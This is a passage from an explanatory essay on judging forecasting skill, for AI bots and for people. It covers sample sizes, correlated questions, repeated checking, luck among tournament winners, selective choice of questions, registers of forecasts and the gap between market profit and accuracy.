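| True gap (points per question) | Questions needed, spread of 18 | Questions needed, spread of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 140 |
| 5 | 100 | 550 |
| 2.5 | 410 | 2,200 |
| 1.25 | 1,650 | 8,800 |

The spread of 42 comes from the second quarter of 2025, when the Pros led by 20 points over 93 questions. About 34 questions would have been enough to confirm that lead. By spring 2026 the bots' forecasts were closer to the Pros', which reduced both the lead and the spread. MacKay shows why the spread falls when forecasts are scored with the Brier score. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is at most 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of questions, whatever the true probabilities are. But the lead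 shrank by a factor of 16 and the spread by a factor of only 2.3, so it became much harder to tell who is better.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' lead fell to 0.26 points the following season, with a p-value of 0.935. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the teams were equally good. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the summer gap was measured less precisely than the spring one. Confirming a true gap of 0.26 points would take about 38,000 questions, even with the spring's lower spread.

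A lead of 1.25 points would be too small to matter to most users. It is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.6% where the other team gave 50%. The interval is more useful as a limit on the size of the gap. If the 99 questions were independent, it is unlikely that the Pros were better by more than about 5 points or the bots by more than about 2.4.

The answer also depends on how the tester compares the forecasters. The Pros scored higher on 64% of the 99 questions in spring, and two equally good teams would split the questions that unevenly only about 1% of the time. The average scores were close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. A writer who wanted a clear result could have found one by counting wins, but an overconfident forecaster also wins most of the time, so winning more often doesn't show that the Pros are better forecasters.

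Other comparisons need similar numbers of questions. In the contest described in *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), AI agents forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket and are scored on how much they improve on the market price's Brier score. Detecting a true improvement of 0.02 takes about 350 questions at 80% power, and detecting 0.01 takes about four times as many. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating with each other. Depending on the setup, the smallest change in log score that the test could reliably detect was between 0.023 and 0.061, or 2.3 to 6.1 points on Metaculus' scale. All four observed changes were too small for the test to detect reliably.

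### What cheap forecasts can buy

A bot that costs $1.40 per question to run could answer 1,650 questions for about $2,300. The ability to answer so many questions is the main statistical benefit of cheap forecasts. If enough questions exist, a bot's maker can run the old and new versions on them to find out whether the new one is 1.25 points better.

Extra questions help much less in comparisons with people, because the people have to answer them too. At 99 questions a season, the Pros would need nearly 17 seasons to reach 1,650. The bots would also change long before then, since Metaculus lets makers update them even during a season, and a record collected over several years would combine results from different forecasters under one name. More questions therefore help most when a bot is compared with another bot or with a market price that exists anyway.

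### Rare disasters

A standard error calculated from a track record reflects only the luck in that record. In its first bot tournament in 2024, Metaculus found that its own bots did very well on more than 90% of questions and made catastrophically bad forecasts on a few.

One of these bots, mf-bot-3, gave the song "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning an MTV award for best K-pop. The median bot gave it 62%, and the song won. mf-bot-3's Peer score on the question was −383, enough to lower an average over 100 questions by almost 4 points. In the interim standings, mf-bot-3 ranked 40th among the bots, but it ranked first when Metaculus compared each bot with the Pros, who had not forecast that question.

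If a bot makes a mistake like this once in 100 questions on average, a record of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing none. The record's average will then be too high and its standard error too small.

Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond*, the 2024 post that describes this tournament, tests two ways of calculating the interval. The t-test, the standard method used above, assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Bootstrapping avoids that assumption by drawing questions at random from the record, allowing repeats, to build thousands of simulated records and then measuring how much their averages vary.

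Bootstrapping gave narrower intervals than the t-test, though Metaculus had expected wider ones. For mf-bot-3, the bootstrap interval was −8 to 20, against −14 to 28 from the t-test. For SynapseSeer, a bot with only five questions' worth of data, it was −4 to 10, against −115 to 130. Bootstrapping only redraws the scores a bot already has, so it can't account for a very bad score that isn't among them. Metaculus chose the t-test because it was more cautious, especially for short records.

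### Related questions share their luck

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox, a viral disease, by the end of the year. The answers all depended partly on how far the strain spread, so a forecaster who was more worried about mpox than her rivals would beat them on most of the questions or lose to them on most. Because the countries differ, the 15 questions give more evidence of skill than a single question would, but much less than 15 independent ones.

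The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the related ones. For n questions in groups of m it is

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the scores on two questions in the same group. If the aim is to compare two forecasters, it is the correlation between their score differences. With 1,000 questions in 50 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the effective sample size is about 150.

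| 1,000 questions arranged as | Effective sample size at a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 separate questions | 1,000 |
| 200 groups of 5 | 455 |
| 50 groups of 20 | 149 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 33 |

A tester who treated the 50 groups of 20 as 1,000 independent questions would calculate a standard error 2.6 times too small. The test would then find a significant difference between two equally good forecasters about 45% of the time instead of 5%.

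Extra questions add little information unless they come from new groups. A group of any size counts for at most 1/ρ independent questions, which is about 3.3 when the correlation ρ is 0.3. Asking ten times as many questions in the same 50 groups, 10,000 in all, would raise the effective sample size only from 149 to 165.

AI forecasting tends to produce this kind of volume, because a program can easily write 20 questions about one news story. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set, along with sufficient size, since correlated outcomes let some forecasters benefit disproportionately from luck. Even weak correlations matter if they extend across a whole set. The roughly 1,000 company figures that will settle Mantic's forecasts all come from the same year and mostly the same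 economy. If the forecast errors on every two figures had a correlation of just 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 20.

### How Metaculus weights related questions

Metaculus gives related questions lower weights, both in the scores and in the standard error. In its 2024 framework, 100 copies of the same question would each get a weight of 1/100. If Metaculus asks a question again later, when the situation may have changed, the second version gets 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Repeats count for less partly because bots can see other people's earlier forecasts and copy them.

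When N questions are logically related, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1). Three such questions get 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions, and six count as 2.4. If Metaculus asked about each of the 64 teams in a basketball championship, the group would count as about six questions.

This formula depends only on the size of the group, so it is right for some correlations and wrong for others. It gives a group of 20 a total weight of 4.2, which is correct if the correlation is 0.2, but at 0.3 the correct weight is 3.0. For the 50 groups of 20, it would give a total of 209 when the correct total at 0.3 is 149. For questions that are similar but not logically linked, such as a politician's approval rating on two dates, Metaculus used its judgment. It acknowledges that reasonable people could choose different weights and that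 its method misses some correlations, but it considers the method much better than treating related questions as independent. That seems right, since a rough weight is usually closer to the correct one than a weight of 1.

The weights had a large effect in the 2024 tournament, where about 60% of the questions had weights between 0.4 and 0.6. In the interim standings, they moved one Metaculus bot up from 13th to 6th, largely because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. They moved another bot, which had answered more than 100 questions, down from 18th to 36th. Metaculus took these changes as a sign of how much noise remained after 100 questions.

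In spring 2026 the weights mattered much less. When Metaculus removed them from the questions that only bots answered, the top ten bots stayed the same, except that the eighth and tenth swapped places. The 99 questions in the comparison with the Pros all had a weight of 1. If some of them were related in ways that favoured one team, the true standard error is larger than 1.82 points, and confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take more than 1,650 questions of the same kind.

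### Checking the scores as they arrive

A 95% interval is valid for someone who decides in advance when to calculate it. Leaderboards change whenever a question resolves, and people tend to check them often and announce a result when it looks clear. If someone compares two equally good forecasters up to ten times, at evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly declaring one better is about 19%. With up to 100 checks, it is about 37%.

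*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that removes this problem. It calculates a confidence sequence, which is a new interval after each outcome, instead of a single interval. The chance that any of these intervals ever misses the true average difference is at most 5%, so an observer can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. The method also avoids uncheckable assumptions about how the forecasts and outcomes came about. Choe and Ramdas tried it on baseball and weather forecasts.

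The method is based on an imaginary gambler who bets before each event that one forecaster will score better than the other. If that forecaster is no better on average, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. An observer who waits for that to happen before declaring a winner will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

An interval that stays valid whenever the results are checked is wider than an ordinary one. In one common construction, for errors that follow a bell curve, it is about 55% wider even at the number of questions for which it works best, so reaching the same precision there takes about 2.4 times as many questions. A bot can answer the extra questions more easily than a person can. The basic method also works better when each outcome arrives before the next forecast, as with daily rain, than in a tournament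 with dozens of questions open at once.

Interim scores can also be misleading because of which questions resolve first. Metaculus gives the example of a ten-year tournament with 100 questions. Each asks whether something will happen before the tournament ends, and each has a 20% chance of Yes, spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about two questions will have resolved, both Yes, because these questions can resolve No only at the end. A forecaster who said 50% for everything will be ahead of one who correctly said 20%, and will tend to stay ahead until the tenth year. Metaculus solves this by leaving each question out of the comparison until its scheduled resolution date, even if the answer is known earlier.

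### The luck of the winner

The more forecasters take part, the more luck the luckiest one is likely to have. Suppose that the 274 bots in the summer 2026 tournament were equally skilled, that their luck was independent, and that each bot's average had a standard error of 1.9 points, the figure for GreeneiBot2, the spring winner. The highest of 274 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.85 standard errors above the middle, so the winner would lead the average bot by about 5 points through luck alone.

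This advantage grows slowly with the number of entrants, and with 10,000 bots it would still be only 7 points. It depends much more on the number of questions. GreeneiBot2's scores had a standard deviation of about 32 points per question, so the standard error over 30 questions would be 5.8 points. The luckiest of 274 equally skilled bots would then average almost +17. The best bots in spring 2026 averaged about that much over nearly 300 questions, which is strong evidence of skill, but the same average over 30 questions would be almost no evidence.

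GreeneiBot2's average of +18.9 over 288 questions is ten standard errors above the field, and luck explains only a small part of it. The order among the leaders is much less certain:

| Rank | Bot | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
| 4 | manticAI | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 |
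| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
| 6 | cassi | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 13.5 | 9.4 to 17.6 |
| 8 | CumulativeBot | 16.0 | 11.2 to 20.9 |
| 9 | mmBot | 13.2 | 9.2 to 17.2 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 |

All ten intervals overlap, and Metaculus concluded that none of the ten had clearly separated itself from the others. The ten averages have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and a typical bot's average has a standard error of about 2.3, so ten equally good bots with independent luck would differ by about this much. The bots may still differ in skill, because selecting the top ten of 173 narrows the spread of their scores, but we can't tell from the table which is best.

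Checking whether two bots' intervals overlap can miss a real difference between them. Bots that answer the same questions often make the same mistakes, which cancel out when a tester compares the bots question by question. The interval for the difference can then be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. Because bots share mistakes, assuming that their luck is independent also exaggerates how much luck helps the winner. Of the ten best-placed makers who answered Metaculus' survey, nine used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. If the 274 bots behaved like 20 independent ones, the luckiest would lead by 3.5 points instead of 5.

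Small leads in contests between people are no more reliable. MacKay won his department's first World Cup tournament, in 2010, over 64 matches. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a winner who leads by more than 0.02 in average Brier score is almost certainly the best forecaster. His own margin was 0.002, and he concludes that he was probably lucky. Most entrants' ranks were reliable only to within three to five places either way. Metaculus ran a competition to find talented undergraduates for the investment firm Bridgewater, and had no answer ready when the firm asked afterwards how much a person's rank would change if the contest were repeated, and whether fifth place was really better than tenth.

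The winner can even be someone who is not among the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants ranged evenly from one who knew every true probability to one whose forecasts were typically off by 30 percentage points. Head to head, the better forecaster usually won. Someone who was typically off by 10 points beat someone off by 15 in 78% of tournaments, and someone off by 20 in 92%. But the most likely winner of the whole tournament was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best contestant never won.

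This happens because the best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score. If every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random can expect to score 29, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Among hundreds of such people, a few will, by luck, lean the right way often enough to score about 23.

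The paradox weakened when Aldous made even the best contestants less accurate. With errors from 15 to 45 points, less skilled contestants were steadily less likely to win, though the winner was still often outside the top few in skill. He also points out that his contestants' errors were independent, while real forecasters see the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Real contests should therefore be less random than his simulation. But a field of hundreds of mediocre bots with deliberately scattered forecasts would be close to his model.

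### Comparing many forecasters at once

A test that is reliable for one comparison becomes unreliable when someone runs it many times and reports the best result. Metaculus gives the example of tossing 100 fair coins five times each. About three will land heads every time, and anyone who looked only at those three would think they were biased. Likewise, if thousands of poor bots competed, some would appear significantly better than the Pros.

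One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when making more comparisons. After the spring tournament, Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots, such as the model used, for a link with their scores. Four had p-values below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The best result in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, for groups of different models that shared the same information, had a p-value of 0.017, but it came from one of four tests. Multiplying that p-value by four, the simplest correction, gives 0.07.

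Metaculus instead made just one comparison with the Pros. It ranks the bots on the questions that only bots answered, combines the ten best into the bot team, and compares this team with the Pros on the other questions. Any luck that put a bot in the top ten doesn't carry over to the comparison unless the two sets of questions are related.

### Whether the same forecasters win again

Comparing the separate sets of questions also shows whether good results last. The ten bots in the spring team were the ten best on the 198 scored questions that only bots answered. On the 99 questions from the same season that the Pros answered too, six of them were again among the ten best bots and four were not. If the ranks were pure luck, we would expect fewer than one to repeat. Part of the overlap comes from participation, since summed scores favour a bot that answers nearly every question in both sets.

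The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for people and bots with about fifty questions, can help show whether the same forecasters do well from one season to the next. In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the top ten of the spring 2026 Cup with the interim summer standings in early July. Only four were still in the top ten: two people (benshindel and MarcosO) and two bots (manticAI and laertes). Preseen's bot had fallen from third to 40th.

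Four repeated names out of ten is weaker evidence of skill than it may seem. More than a thousand people entered the spring Cup, but only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of its questions. If the top ten in both seasons were drawn at random from those 54, about two names would appear twice on average, and four or more would appear twice about 7% of the time. The interim standings also covered only part of the summer's questions.

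By August 20 the repeaters looked stronger, with three of the spring top ten now in the top five. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with Preseen, lists laertes first with 661 points, benshindel second with 621 and manticAI fifth with 533. Their order is weak evidence of who is more skilled. If scores in the Cup varied as much from question to question as GreeneiBot2's did in the bot tournament, luck would typically move a total over fifty questions by more than 200 points, and only 128 points separated first place from fifth.

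Past winners usually do worse in later contests, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A top score normally reflects both skill and good luck, and only the skill carries over. Suppose that luck gives forecasters' average scores in a fifty-question contest a standard deviation of 4.5 points per question, and that their true averages also have a standard deviation of 4.5. Half of the variance in the results is then luck, and someone who scored 20 points above the field's average should expect to score about 10 above it next time.

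The best-known exception comes from the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters. The organisers moved each year's top performers into elite teams. Mellers and colleagues, whom Aldous quotes, reported in 2015 that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions on many topics, despite the decline expected from regression to the mean. Aldous questions the assumption behind this selection, because in his simulations one tournament of 100 questions was not enough to identify the best forecasters.

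Luck is unlikely to explain accuracy that lasts over hundreds of new questions. But the superforecasters were put in elite teams once they were selected, and this may account for some of their later success. If so, their record is stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for the claim that their first-year scores measured individual skill.

Past accuracy does seem to be informative about individual forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used several seasons of tournaments to test a measure based on forecasters' written reasons for their predictions. The measure did better than older ways of scoring text but no better than the forecaster's accuracy in earlier seasons. The main analysis included people with as few as five scored forecasts in the previous season, which is far too few to reliably rank one such person above another.

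## Choosing which questions to answer

A long record narrows the margin of error on a forecaster's average score, but it doesn't correct for the forecaster's choice of questions. Someone can score well over hundreds of questions because they were easy, or because few good forecasters had answered them. People have always been able to pick their questions, but software can search thousands of open questions for favorable ones with little effort.

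### Easy questions and raw scores

Even forecasts that give the true probability get worse Brier scores on less certain events. The expected score is 0.24 for events that are 60% likely and 0.0475 for events that are 95% likely. Suppose a site has 100 questions about each kind of event. An expert knows every probability, while a novice's forecasts are always ten percentage points too low, at 50% and 85%.

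| Forecaster | Questions answered | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | All 200 | 0.144 |
| Novice | All 200 | 0.154 |
| Expert | Only the 60% events | 0.240 |
| Novice | Only the 95% events | 0.058 |

Skipping the uncertain events improves the novice's score by 0.096, while becoming as good as the expert would improve it by only 0.010.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested a system that searched the news and used versions of GPT-4 to forecast 914 questions from five platforms. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.134 on questions from Metaculus and 0.219 on questions from Manifold. The Metaculus questions were easier, since the crowd scored 0.104 on them and 0.200 on the Manifold ones. The system trailed the crowd by 0.030 on Metaculus and 0.019 on Manifold. The researchers could have reported a low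 Brier score by using only the Metaculus questions, or a small gap to the crowd by using only the Manifold ones.

### Stale questions and weak rivals

Relative scores, such as the Peer score, depend much less on how hard the questions are, but they reward forecasters for finding questions that others have forecast badly.

Forecasters can raise their scores by looking for stale questions, where most forecasts date from before some important news. A forecast on Metaculus can stand for months after its author has lost interest. Suppose everyone on a question said 60%, and a government then announces that the event will go ahead. A newcomer who notices the announcement before the others can say 98% without using any judgment, and she gets a Peer score of +49 for the remaining time if the event happens.

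Peer Accuracy, the Metaculus ranking that divides by coverage, doesn't prevent this. If a bot joined 300 such questions for the last tenth of each, it would reach the minimum coverage of 30 with an average of +49. Metaculus has considered a ranking that would count only a forecaster's last forecast before the Community Prediction is revealed, which would not reward searching for stale questions.

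Another way to raise a Peer score is to look for weak rivals. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and a forecaster knows this. Her expected Peer score is +2.6 if the others say 70% and +19.3 if they say 50%. Someone who wrongly says 70% against rivals at 50% can expect +16.7, so a mediocre forecaster among weak rivals looks much better than a perfect one among good rivals.

Weak spots of this kind can last. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Better-informed traders could correct the prices, but only if enough of them take an interest. The paper cites an experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets with fewer traders. A bot could collect relative points by forecasting below the crowd on every question about a personal goal.

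Correcting a neglected forecast helps whoever relies on it, so some of the points a forecaster earns by doing so are deserved. But those points are a poor guide to how the same forecaster would do on a question that many good forecasters have studied. Tournaments that rank by summed scores limit the benefit of picking questions, since a skipped question earns zero.

### Publishing only the hits

Someone who predicts 1,000 events that each have a 5% chance of happening should see about 50 of them happen. If the events are independent, the number will usually be between 36 and 64. By publicising only the correct predictions, this person could appear to have foreseen about 50 surprises. At the prices bot makers have reported, the 1,000 predictions would cost between $4 and $1,400.

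The trick works best if he leaves out the probabilities. If he had said 5% each time, the 50 hits alone would have a terrible Brier score of 0.9025. The trick works better with bets. A contract bought for 5 cents that pays $1 makes a profit of 1,900%, and he can show 50 such trades even if all 1,000 only broke even.

A researcher or company can also test many models, prompts or months and report only the best. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) tested bets based on the forecasts of 18 AI models. Their main tables show five leading combinations of model and prompt, all of which made money in simulation. They also state that most models lost money, and they give the full results in an appendix. A company's advertisement might include only those five combinations.

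### What a register of forecasts prevents

A register is a list in which a forecaster enters every forecast, with its probability and the time, before anyone knows the outcome. If nobody can delete or change the entries, the forecaster can't hide misses, backdate a forecast or change a 40% probability to 70% afterwards. A forecaster with 50 successful predictions and 950 failed ones would have all 1,000 on the list.

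Polymarket has a register of this kind because it settles its trades on a public blockchain. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) uses it to estimate the gains and losses of 1,541,104 wallets, or trading accounts. About 69% had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89% of all the gains. Traders can't erase losing trades from this record, but one person can open twenty wallets and later show only the most successful, just as someone who makes several bots can show only the best one.

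A register also omits the questions a forecaster considered but chose not to answer. The novice who answers only questions about events that are 95% likely could publish a complete and honest register and still have a Brier score of 0.058. To prevent this, forecasters would have to commit in advance to a set of questions, such as every question in a named tournament, so that readers could see which ones they skipped. They would also have to disclose how many other bots or accounts they run.

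### Choosing well as a skill

Knowing which questions one can answer well is a useful skill in itself. A company that asks an analyst for advice would rather hear that she has no view than get a bad forecast. A rule that makes everyone answer every question gives no credit for this skill.

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues used a method from educational testing in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* to estimate forecasters' ability and question difficulty together in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) added data on which questions each person had chosen. They found that good forecasters tend to choose more questions than bad ones, and that including these choices gave better estimates of ability than using the forecasts alone. They suggest that the model could also give forecasters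 new incentives to take part.

This result is mostly about how many questions people answered. People who answer more may be more motivated, and may improve with practice. The number of answers is also much less informative for bots, because a bot usually answers every question unless its maker programs it not to.

Evidence is mixed on whether people can pick the questions they will forecast well. In one earlier experiment with general-knowledge questions, crowds were more accurate when people chose their own questions. Forecasting may be different, because nobody knows the answers yet. In the first of two experiments in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience* (2021), 307 novices recruited online ranked 25 questions by how much they wanted to forecast them. Everyone then got their top three, but half were told that the questions had been picked at random. The two groups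 were about equally accurate.

In the second experiment, 270 people forecast three questions each. Some had no choice, while others picked their three from a menu of 5, 10, 15 or 25. Those with larger menus tended to say they knew more about their topics, but they were not measurably more accurate. With only three forecasts per person, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also doesn't show whether experienced forecasters choose better than novices.

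### Letting an AI system choose

Halawi and colleagues showed early on that an AI system can benefit from choosing which questions to answer. They used an older set of questions to learn when their system did well compared with the crowd, then applied the resulting rules to the 914 test questions. The system made up to five forecasts per question, on simulated dates.

| Forecasts included | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
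|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Only the first three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| At least five relevant articles found | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 |

With all three conditions applied, the system answered 43% of the questions and made 22% of the forecasts. Its raw score became much worse, but it went from losing to the crowd by 0.030 to beating it by 0.007. The system rarely gave low probabilities, so it fell furthest behind the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, and the conditions removed those questions.

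The system's lead over the crowd was small, at a little more than 1.5 standard errors. That is less than the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance, and Halawi and colleagues note that their standard errors are probably too small. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, so neither the system's nor the crowd's forecasts were very informative on the remaining questions. The rule for when to answer also depended on the crowd's forecast, so the system could not have applied it to a new question that nobody had forecast.

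Some later models beat a strong benchmark, the market price, without such help. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro each forecast between about 870 and 1,140 events, and their Brier scores on those events were better than the market price's by 0.003 to 0.008.

For other models, the benefit of choosing depends on whether they are right when they disagree strongly with the market. Gu and colleagues compared how often models picked the winning side at different distances from the market price. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus did about as well on large disagreements as on small ones, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 did much worse as the disagreement grew. If those two had answered only the questions on which they differed most from the market, the selection would have included many of their worst mistakes.

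### Profit as a track record

Traders in a prediction market choose which questions to answer. They buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents can serve as a forecast of about 60%. A trader loses nothing by ignoring markets where the price looks right.

The founder of the AI forecasting company Preseen told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market, doubling the money about every two weeks. When asked whether he could do it again over the next seven months, which would have made him more than $100 billion, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs had begun to compete with him.

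His answer points to a difference between profit and accuracy. The profit depended on finding badly priced contracts before others did, and on how much other traders were willing to bet at those prices. The AI would earn less once those contracts were gone, even if it remained just as accurate. It also bet only in markets where it saw a profit, so the result gives little idea of how well it forecasts questions picked by someone else.

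Luck could produce such a story too. If prices were fair, a trader would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. If the owners of 1.5 million wallets all tried, up to about 27 could succeed, and journalists would hear from the winners. There is other evidence of Preseen's skill. Its bots did well in the spring 2026 bot tournament, and one came first in a Metaculus finance contest, ahead of all the human entrants.

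### When profit and accuracy disagree

Gu and colleagues worked out how the two are related. Let f be the forecast, m the market price and t the true probability. A trader who buys 2(f − m) contracts, and so bets more when the disagreement is larger, has an expected profit before trading costs of

2(f − m)(t − m) = [(m − t)² − (f − t)²] + (f − m)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement, which is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore has a positive expected profit with this strategy, if trading costs are low enough. Gu and colleagues prove that it is essentially the only strategy with this guarantee when accuracy is measured by the Brier score. There is a corresponding strategy for the log score.

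The formula also shows why a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can make money. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the forecaster says 90%. Her expected Brier score is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the market. She buys 0.8 contracts for 40 cents, and the expected payout is 48 cents, a return of 20%. She profits on average despite her overconfidence because the true chance, like her forecast, is above the price.

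A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can also lose money by betting badly when there are more than two possible outcomes. In another example from Gu and colleagues, the market gives three outcomes 10%, 89% and 1%, the forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. Both forecasts are far off, but the forecaster's is slightly closer. If she bets only on the first outcome, where she disagrees most with the market, she pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5.

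Gu and colleagues then applied the strategy to 94,453 archived AI forecasts on events from Kalshi and Polymarket. The simulation assumed that the bets would not move the prices. The return on the money spent divides into the same two parts:

| Model (prompt version) | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
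| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3% |

Both versions of GPT-5.5 were less accurate than the market but still made a profit, although version C's profit could easily be luck. Profit before costs suggests that a forecaster has information the market price does not yet include, even if its stated probabilities are poor, so moving the price slightly toward the forecast would make the price more accurate. Halawi and colleagues saw the same effect in 2024. Their system was clearly worse than the crowd, but an average that gave the crowd four times as much weight as the system scored 0.146, against 0.149 for the crowd alone.

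Betting costs matter a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 1,367 Kalshi events by betting $1 on every market, on whichever side the forecast favoured. GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.187, but it got back only 94 cents per dollar. Among the five models in the main comparison, Grok-4 ranked second on Brier score but fourth on return, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked third on Brier score and second on return. A trader who skipped the bets where the forecast barely differed from the price would probably have lost less.

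Gu and colleagues also tested their strategy with real money. Over 26 days in April and May 2026, an agent using Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 on Kalshi. The agent traded in 129 markets, after a filter set in advance had removed ambiguous contracts and settings where language models are known to forecast badly. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return would have been 24% instead of 80%. The researchers describe this as a test of whether the strategy could survive real trading costs, and say it can't establish a reliable edge.

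Traders who are right more often don't always make more money. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Della Vedova analysed 222 million trades and found that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. Automated traders typically bought more than eight days before a contract ended. Ordinary traders bought about three days before, when prices had already moved.

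Accuracy here means the share of trades on the winning side, whatever the price. Someone who buys contracts at 85 cents has to be right 85% of the time to break even, while at 50 cents they only have to be right half the time. So the study shows that picking winners isn't profitable if the price is too high, but not that accurate probabilities are useless.

Results can also depend on a single event. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated that a trader who trusted Polymarket's prices and bet against Kalshi on the 2024 US presidential race would have made 73 cents per dollar. In the governor races, the same approach would have lost money, while trusting Kalshi and betting against Polymarket would have made 23 cents per dollar. The presidential figure comes from one national election, so it is weak evidence that Polymarket's prices were generally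 better.

### Whether profitable traders stay profitable

A profit is better evidence of skill if the trader repeats it. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that monthly performance was modestly persistent. They warn that this may reflect how the sample was selected rather than skill.

Jia and Sun followed 1,101 wallets that looked skilled from their past trading. Those that made a profit one week had 2.63 times higher odds of making one the next week. Much of this difference came from wallets with no gain or loss. Without those observations, knowing the previous week's result improved the Brier score for predictions of the next week's result only from 0.248 to 0.246.

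They also used simulated traders to test how easily luck can be mistaken for skill. When their test ignored that many trades depend on the same events, between 12.5% and 39.4% of its findings of skill were false. With a test that accounted for this, the rate was about 0.5%.

In a third study, researchers at London Business School and Yale looked for skill by comparing traders' bets with bets in random directions. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket* reports that 3.14% of 1.7 million accounts were skilled winners, and that only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, adds that 44% of the skilled traders still showed skill in data the researchers had not used to identify them. This is far more than luck would produce, so some traders have lasting skill, but a list of the most profitable accounts is a bad way to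 find them.

Jia and Sun also tried to profit from such lists by copying the trades of promising wallets. In simulated trading, 283 purchases that cost about $693 made a $44 profit, but they would have lost $12 without a single trade on the cryptocurrency ether that made $56. When Jia and Sun traded with real money, they missed that trade and lost $3 on 20 purchases.

Some profits come from inside information. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, states that most of the documented suspicious trading in prediction markets took place on Polymarket. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winnings. But profit alone doesn't distinguish a good forecaster from someone who already knew the answer.

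### Who writes the questions

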